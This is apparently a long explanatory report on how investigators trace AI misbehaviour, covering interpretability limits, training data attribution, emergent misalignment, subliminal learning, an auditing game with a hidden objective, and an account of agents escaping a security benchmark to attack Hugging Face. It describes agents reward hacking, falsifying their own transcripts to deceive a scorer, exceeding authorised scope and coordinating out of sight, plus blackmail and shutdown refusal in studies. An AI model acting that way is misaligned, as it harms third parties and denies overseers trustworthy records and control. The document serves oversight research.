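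The same difficulty arises when a transcript contains two errors that are each sufficient for failure. Copying a working part into a failing run helps, because its effect is visible even if a backup exists. Researchers can also calculate what a part adds directly to the logits, or disable it together with its suspected backups. A repair that removes only the part named in the findings may leave the behaviour largely in place, because its backups can take over.

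Some attention heads consistently make the right answer less likely. If researchers find half the helpful parts and none of the harmful ones, their explanation can seem to account for all of the model's performance. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

### Different explanations that fit equally well

Many studies try to identify a circuit, the subset of a network's connections that carries out some behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests whether a behaviour has only one circuit. The researchers trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Because they had checked every candidate, more computing power would not have resolved this ambiguity.

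In larger networks, the analyst's choices also affect the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of measure and the way the prompt is altered can change the interpretation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used GPT-2 small and the task with John and Mary to test seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the effect. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing the circuit's size and the layers it mainly used.

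Two randomly chosen analyses reached different conclusions 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion, from 41% of analyses, placed the behaviour in a large circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, placed it in a small circuit in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. Some of this disagreement came from differences in size, but when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only which layers they used, the conclusions still differed in 27% of pairs. Random circuits of matched size differed in 38% of pairs, so the method does find something real, but it isn't reliable enough for two investigators to expect the same answer.

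The random seed made almost no difference. The choice of measure mattered most, but 59% of pairs that used the same measure still disagreed. Mahale studied one old, small model and one task, and more than half of the analyses he kept used the same measure, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The disagreement is still a good reason to distrust an internal explanation that rests on a single analysis.

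Mahale proposes accepting a conclusion only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. Even his most lenient threshold was 80%, compared with the 41% he found. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests a ten-step check for patching experiments. The reviewer starts from a stated hypothesis and the complete code and prompts, reproduces some of the results, and repeats them with other measures, prompts and seeds. This would show how fragile a finding is, but no check can distinguish between circuits that really do fit equally well.

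### What the replacement model misses

The accuracy of the replacement model also limits an attribution graph. The largest replacement model for Haiku had 30 million features and still left a reconstruction error of about 22%. The graph represents this error as error terms, which influence other nodes but have no incoming edges, so investigators cannot trace them further back. When a request for malicious software had scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where Haiku's refusal came from. Their features had been learned from more ordinary text. A hazardous discovery is also likely to involve unusual material, so the method may fail more often in the cases investigators care about most.

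Reusing the attention patterns leaves another gap. Haiku answers "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 listed as option B. The graph shows that B was marked as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns. An agent must constantly pick out the relevant lines of a long transcript, so attention probably affects many of the choices an investigator would want explained.

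Experiments on the original model can reveal whether a graph is misleading. Ameisen and colleagues calculated one feature's influence on another from the graph, then compared it with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. They found a fairly good correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the original model and the replacement model. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about a short link than about a long chain, and investigators should test each link they intend to rely on.

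### From one token to a whole run

Each attribution graph explains the choice of a single token. That suits a refusal, because Haiku usually starts one with "I". An agent's decision to investigate a crash may have no such token, because the agent may have decided several sentences before it writes "Let me look at this crash". A long run also contains many decisions. If graphs gave insight into a quarter of them, and each success were independent of the others, the chance of explaining all five of five important decisions would be about one in a thousand.

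Verbal descriptions are quicker to read, but they too become impractical for long transcripts. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer of a million-token run would take 500 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Describing only a sample takes less compute, but it can miss the important passage. When they described 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed suspicion of a test less often than the model's written reasoning did. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside a written suspicion showed no sign of it.

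Investigators can work around this by deciding where to look before they examine the network's internals. They can replay the run and resample its sentences to narrow thousands of steps to a few, then read and change the activations around those steps and restart the agent to see whether the outcome changes. In the invented case, this might establish what the model represented just after the crash at step 41. Investigators would still have to rely on the transcript for the 40 steps before the crash and the hours after it.

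## Which part of the training produced the behaviour?

Even if investigators find out what the network represented just after the crash at step 41, they won't know why the model reacts to crashes that way or whether its successor will do the same. Both depend on training, and a developer who finds the part of training that produced the behaviour can change it for every later model.

Training data attribution estimates which training examples made a given output more likely. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn, so researchers try to calculate the effect from the model they already have.

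### The influence function

The usual calculation is the influence function, a statistical technique from the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled it up to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The influence function measures how the model would change if one example counted a little more during training, which is slightly different from identifying which part of the training produced the behaviour.

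The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts an example z. Training looks for the weights θ* that make the average loss L(θ) as small as possible. At θ* the gradient of L, which lists how fast L changes as each weight changes, is zero. Now let one example, z_m, count extra by a small amount ε. The best weights shift to a new θ, where

∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓ(z_m, θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

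H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z_m, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z_m, θ*).

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average loss rises as the weights move away from θ*. Let φ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. By the chain rule, the influence of the example on the behaviour is

dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_m, θ*).

The factors, from right to left, are the example's push on the weights, how far the weights move against the resistance of the rest of the data, and how much that movement changes the behaviour. Removing one of n examples amounts to setting ε to −1/n.

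For example, a model with a single weight θ might predict y as θx. Its three training examples (x, y) are (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 4). With the loss ½(θx − y)², the best weight is 2 and the Hessian is the average of x², which is also 2. If the behaviour is the prediction at x = 3, its value is 3θ, or 6, and its gradient with respect to θ is 3.

| Example | Gradient of its loss | Influence on the prediction | Estimated change if removed | Actual change after refitting |
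|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| (1, 3) | −1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates have the right sign but are a sixth too small, because removing one example in three is not a slight change. With thousands of examples this particular error would almost vanish. The example (2, 4) has no influence because the model already predicts it exactly.

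### From one weight to billions

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to compute. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds the Hessian from much smaller matrices. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, up from the previous maximum of 300 million for this kind of study. To save more computation, they left out the attention heads and searched only a fraction of the pre-training text.

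In one test case, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses because it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, and one was about Anglican bishops. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. This suggests that the larger model drew on stories about wanting to survive. But the influence was spread across many passages, so nobody could identify a single source.

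Grosse and colleagues warn that for neural networks the scores poorly match the results of retraining. The derivation assumes that training has reached the best possible weights, which it rarely does. They treat the scores as estimates of how the model responds to small changes near its trained weights, and expect the scores to miss larger reorganisations of the network. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) adds that the effect of a single example is spread across so many weights that it is hard to separate from noise.

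Researchers therefore check the scores by retraining the model without the highest-scoring examples. They compare the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random. Repeating pre-training is too expensive, so most tests use fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a few thousand examples.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can have effects that are hard to predict from the training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some arguments that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

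In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause inside the network. They found that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not produce the effect, so the errors caused it, not the extra training.

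To find out what the errors had changed, Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to draw out bad behaviour, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
3. They strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original model to see which ones made it misbehave, and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned models to see whether the misbehaviour stopped.
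4. They read the texts that activated the features that passed both tests.

The strongest feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. They propose that the model learned to imitate such characters during pre-training. These characters would give wrong advice, so strengthening the feature helps the model fit the new data, but it also brings out the characters' other traits. The evidence for the feature's role is good, because adjusting it could both increase and reduce the behaviour. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that fine-tuning also weakens other features, and that restoring some of these reverses the misbehaviour.

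The comparison can reveal a problem before ordinary tests do. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. However, the researchers knew what misbehaviour to look for, could reproduce it easily, and were comparing two models separated by one short round of training. An investigator of a hazardous discovery may have none of these advantages. Choosing a "before" model can also be hard when months of training separate releases.

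The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that training on insecure code caused consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both very large. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families tested, but it included no small models. Bad advice seems to cause misalignment in a wider range of models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned.

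Vetter and colleagues then tried to trace the persona features back to pre-training. Since the developers had not published their data, they searched a million web documents from an open collection for those that activated the features most. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and "harmful agency". Fine-tuning the models on these documents did not reliably make them misbehave, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that an AI model had written from the same material did. The match in meaning between the documents and the features therefore doesn't show that the documents taught the models to misbehave. The format of the examples, or something in the way AI models write, also mattered.

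### Which of the bad examples mattered

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used influence functions to find out whether some bad examples do more damage than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and scored each piece by its influence on the model's misaligned answers. They then tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the data to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each.

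| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random examples | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, as rated by a safety classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful, as rated by the same classifier | About 47% |

The scores clearly contain information that the classifier's ratings do not. But removing the 1,180 most influential examples prevented only about a ninth of the misaligned answers, because the examples can replace one another. Training on a random 5% of them, about 300, produced roughly the full effect. The same problem arises when an agent's run contains two errors that are each sufficient on their own, but here it involves thousands of examples. No single example was necessary, and almost any few hundred would have caused the misalignment.

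The scores also depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen and Llama models and found that scores from one model helped filter the data for another, but not as well as that other model's own scores. An outside investigator who has to work with a substitute model will therefore probably get a rougher answer.

Ordinary influence functions can also respond to the wrong aspect of an output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) examined an answer that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The highest-scoring training examples under the standard method were about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. The researchers therefore replaced the answer in the formula with the activity of an internal direction that represents a trait such as "evil". The highest-scoring examples were then about slavery, conspiracy theories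 and crime. When the researchers filtered four datasets of mixed good and bad examples and retrained, this version beat the standard one on all four.

They also tried a much faster method, which skips the Hessian and measures how strongly each example activates the "evil" direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while the influence function took 1,161 seconds. It also performed best of all on a real collection of chat data. A model trained on the 5% of the data that the method rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and scored 0.8 out of 100 for evil instead of 2.3. But the method sometimes failed completely when the training data were about something remote from the behaviour, such as maths with deliberate mistakes. Investigators most need help in these cases, because a person reading the data would miss the connection too.

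Scores from Concept Influence and standard influence functions correlated only moderately, at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A developer disputing whose data caused the harm would have an obvious reason to do so. Investigators could guard against this by choosing the method before seeing any scores and confirming the result by retraining.

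### Behaviour learned from rewards

Developers increasingly train agents with reinforcement learning, where the training examples are the model's own attempts at a task. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution works in this setting by planting a habit in a small model. Early in training, some attempts earned a bonus if they contained the nonsense word "QZXBT", and the model learned to produce it whenever a prompt contained "frobnitz". Nautiyal therefore knew which attempts had caused the habit.

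In an earlier, very similar set-up, retraining the model without the rewarded attempts made the habit less frequent by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random attempts changed nothing. The rewarded attempts had therefore helped cause the habit, and investigators could detect this by retraining.

The attribution methods mostly identified the steps at which the model learned anything at all. About 40% of the attempts they ranked highest had taught the habit, compared with 9% by chance, but Nautiyal got much the same result by ranking attempts by the size of their gradient, without any reference to the habit. Among the steps at which the model learned something, the methods did no better than chance at picking out the attempts that taught the habit. When he scored attempts one by one, the results changed from run to run. The study covers one small model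 and an artificial habit, but it shows that an attribution method can easily look accurate for the wrong reason.

Investigators can also find when in training the behaviour began. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular points and can test them for the behaviour. If the behaviour persists once it appears, six tests are enough to find the first of 64 checkpoints that shows it, because each test halves the range. The timing doesn't fully explain the behaviour, however. Nautiyal's model could learn its habit from rewards only because he had first shown it ten written examples. Tests for frequent use of the word might date the habit to the reinforcement stage, and investigators could then overlook those examples.

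A more useful clue may be which behaviour the rewards favoured. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how investigators traced a harmless habit to its source. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Investigators found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs that mentioned them higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

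This didn't explain why goblins also appeared when the setting was off. OpenAI tracked both conditions through training and found that the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. The company also found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for further training, which can reinforce a habit that was rewarded earlier. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and used the words even more than its predecessor. The post doesn't report a retraining with only that reward removed, which would have tested the reward's effect directly. Still, the timing, the concentration in one setting and the reward scores all support the explanation that the reward produced the habit.

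Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 showed when it attacked real systems. The company examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause. Transcripts from reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on, as it should have if the rewards favoured it directly. Adding training tasks about good conduct reduced the biased reasoning but didn't identify its source.

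Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains most of why some of its models break out of a restricted environment more readily than others. In support, it cites a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it deliberately trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking. In a simulation, this version carried out parts of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the ordinary models did. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. The role of training in the real attack is also unsettled. The attack happened during a training run, and Willison (2026) suspects that this is central to explaining the attack.

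A developer can act before it has identified a definite cause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, added a classifier to detect misconduct in them, and kept some paused until staff could review them by hand.

### When the cause is a gap in the data

Some behaviour comes from what the training left out. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test scenario. The training meant to make the models helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, the tendency might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pre-training.

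The researchers favour the last explanation. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools, whereas the model acts as an agent in the blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in a related scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a rogue computer from science fiction. Finally, misalignment fell during reinforcement learning, when it should have risen if the rewards were the cause.

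Researchers then changed the training data and measured the effect. Training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down a chance to do something unethical. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

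These results fit the idea of a gap, but a remedy can work without addressing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache. Better stories might have suppressed a tendency that came from somewhere else. The fall in misalignment during reinforcement learning is stronger evidence, because it counts directly against explanations that attribute the behaviour to the rewards.

Investigators can't easily use training data attribution to find gaps in the training data, because influence scores rank only the examples the model learned from. The same formula can estimate what effect an additional example would have had, but an investigator has to think of that example first.

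### The auditing game

All of these methods require access to the training data, and a 2025 experiment suggests how much that access matters. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an auditing game, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in the reward model, the system that scores outputs during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this objective. Other teams had to find the objective by questioning the model, examining its activations or analysing the training data.

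Several teams identified the objective and the biases that the model exploited. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. That is only one failure, and different people might have succeeded with the same access. A planted objective may also be unusually easy to find in the data, because someone had to put it there. The data aren't always necessary. In a later trial with a version of Haiku, AI agents sometimes found a similar hidden goal from descriptions of the model's activations. But a regulator or an injured company would normally have no more access than the team that failed.

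### Traits that leave no trace in the text

Even an investigator with all the data may find nothing in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that never mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
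2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on these numbers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on lists of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in up to 50.4% of answers with its standard instructions, and in up to 97.9% when the instructions identified it as ChatGPT. A person could read all 10,000 lists without finding any mention of wolves, and a filter for harmful content would pass them. If a dangerous tendency can spread in the same way, finding nothing suspicious in the training data doesn't rule it out as the source.

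The effect is fragile, however. Both figures came from students that had the same instructions in training and in testing. When the researchers removed the standard instructions for the test, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, so they conclude that it is an artefact of LoRA. That may be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Nief and colleagues say that OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes it as training all the weights. If that is right, and was already true in 2025, LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

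Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers found the signal without reading the numbers for meaning. The researchers located the few digits where the teacher's prediction differed from the student's. When they excluded those digits from training, the trait no longer passed to the student. An investigator could do the same only with access to the teacher, so developers would need to record which model generated each dataset and what instructions it had at the time.

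## What did the investigation of the Hugging Face attack establish?

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks, and had meant to isolate them from one another. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI didn't know its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behavior.

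The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes three visits to OpenAI's offices, six days in all, where they spoke with nine researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

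The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records came from 7 July or later.

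The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore had to work from the records, without the replays and resampling that Anthropic used on its own incidents.

### Rebuilding the events

The agents had used a shared store of software packages as a message board. OpenAI supplied a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also gave them transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, about 1,300 by the end.

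The messages were short and cryptic, and most of the transcripts ran to many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 30 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents search the transcripts for where each important message was written and where others read it and reacted. They could then follow a project from the agent that proposed it, through those that worked on it, to the result. In *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh that before this the investigators had known the agents sent one another orders and vetoes, but not whether the orders had any effect or were "some sort of weird play-acting".

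Matching messages to agents also showed how incomplete the set of transcripts was. On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of these to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It invited the investigators back to study a wider set of transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

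| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% |

In a new sample of 100 messages from the wider set, the AI agents found the exact action behind 93, identified a likely author for six more and failed on one. With one failure in 100, the investigators probably had the author of between 95% and nearly all of the messages. Their coverage of activity is lower because many transcripts have gaps or break off early.

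Cotra says that nearly the whole story emerged on the third visit, which might not have happened without this check. But the sample came from the main board, so it can't reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. Some agents did exchange files on outside services, and the investigators' searches suggest but don't prove that this was a small part of the traffic.

The investigators also needed times to put events in order. The transcripts gave only rough start and end times, but agents often came across the real time while they worked, for example in a web server's reply. The investigators used these times as fixed points and spaced the other actions evenly between them. If an agent saw 14:00 at action 200 and 14:10 at action 300, they assigned 14:05 to action 250, even if one slow command had taken up most of the ten minutes.

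The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time and predicting it from the neighbouring known times. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and times inside a cluster are easy to predict. The worst prediction was about nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' estimates were accurate to within seconds where the transcript had shown a time, and to within a few minutes for actions in between.

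The estimated times are accurate enough to show which project grew out of which, but not always which agent had an idea first. Three agents seem to have falsified entries in their own transcripts shortly before the agent whose method spread to the others did. Wijk and colleagues can't say whether the board overlooked those three or the estimated times are wrong.

### From an impossible task to an attack

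An ExploitGym task asks an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. They didn't intend this, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets that let them run for days. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and found traces of one another in the package store. Late on 8 July, one of them posted a request for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

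According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way within four hours to work out the flag for any task without solving it. They could have passed by submitting those flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained them. The agents spent the following days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

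Hundreds of agents worked on this together. Some tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, some tried to falsify their transcripts, and some tried to find out how the scorer worked. Several experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, and agents with little budget left often volunteered to run these. One agent that still had a large budget gave in to pressure from the others, reasoning "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it had little to lose because it had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and believed that the scorer would fail it anyway.

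The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the research on the scorer. Agents were looking there for records of earlier test runs that would show how the scoring worked. On 11 July one of them found a way in, and within hours hundreds had joined. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours took part. In total, about 700 agents took part, including those that only did preparatory work, such as searching for login details.

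Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control ended their runs, but they don't know what. That gap is surprising, because the stoppage did more to wind down the attack than anything else they describe. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

No single message seems to have been decisive. The collaboration would probably have begun without the request for help, because other agents had started a different board about five hours before the main one. Agents also seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes twice. When copies of one model work on similar tasks, several are likely to have the same idea, so stopping any one of them would achieve little.

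The impossible tasks are a better candidate for a cause. Forlini reports that OpenAI found 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. If difficulty had made no difference, the share would have been near 22%. This is only a correlation, and nobody could restart the main model with solvable tasks to see whether a board would form. The impossible tasks also weren't sufficient, since most of the agents never found the board. Wijk and colleagues also mention the number of agents running at once and the size of their budgets, so the answer to the question OpenAI added concerns OpenAI's choices as well as the benchmark.

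### Why the agents joined

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading for the investigators, sorted the reasons 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could give more than one reason.

| Stated reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
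| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was labelled as the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the reason a model writes down may not be why it acted. The order of events is better evidence. The agents could produce any flag more than two days before the attack, so they had little need to steal answers, which was the common press explanation for the attack. But this doesn't establish why each of the 700 agents took part. Cotra told Dwarkesh that many joined without a specific reason, because a project was under way and might turn out to be useful.

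Many of the agents knew that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, had kept writing that its targets were simulated. It is less certain how many of the agents in the attack knew they were exceeding their task, because the investigators looked for this knowledge in only 10 to 30 transcripts.

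A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried. A few agents did set limits. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher asking for access to some data, because it regarded the email as social engineering. This second agent had the same name as the agent that found the way into Hugging Face.

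### Records that the agents had altered

Wijk and colleagues had to allow for the possibility that the agents had edited their own logs. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain commands or results that the agents had falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB had no reason to suspect that the driving software had edited Uber's log, and it could compare the log with Volvo's own recorders.

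The investigators could recognise the falsified entries because the agents did not disguise their chains of thought. An agent would write that it was about to falsify a result, then produce a result that did not match the command, then write that the trick had worked. An agent that also disguised its reasoning would have been much harder to catch.

The figure of 96 is a minimum. An earlier search for deception missed the falsified entries, and the later search that found them still overlooked several cases, including one by the agent that started the main board. Every falsified entry the investigators saw was a small, obvious test. They argue that if agents had gone on to hide something large, they would also have found some half-successful attempts. This argument is reasonable because the agents shared their methods and failures openly on the board, but it depends on a search that had already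 missed easy cases.

Estimates of how many agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts are even less precise, ranging from 20% under a strict definition to about 50% under a lenient one. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. That matters for judging the agents' motives, but a falsified entry misleads an investigator just as much whoever it was meant for.

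The agents could have altered the board too. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues found only failed attempts to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from the week before the copy.

Having both the agents' transcripts and their message board helped the investigators because the agents' machines sometimes reset. A reset wiped the latest part of an agent's transcript and its memory of that work, but left its messages on the board. In the coverage check, the investigators traced two messages to gaps left by resets. The agent that sent them later wrote that it was seeing messages it didn't remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the transcripts of 3% to 4% of the agents' activity on the board.

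### An AI model as investigator

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack it was now helping to investigate. The investigators had it go through all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or helping other agents. It listed the relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The reports came to well over a thousand pages, and three people could check only a small part of them.

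Some of the errors they caught were serious. One copy of the model left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but the work would have taken 30 years, which no one had.

The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The model's report did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of the model to review the case, it replied that the first copy might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the code.

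Wijk and colleagues did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Cotra called their method "completely not robust" to a model that held back the most worrying material. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) treats the case as a test of whether people can use AI to counter a rogue AI, and writes that the idea "came up short". This is a fair warning about trust, but it understates what the model made possible, since three people could not have traced these projects in six days without it.

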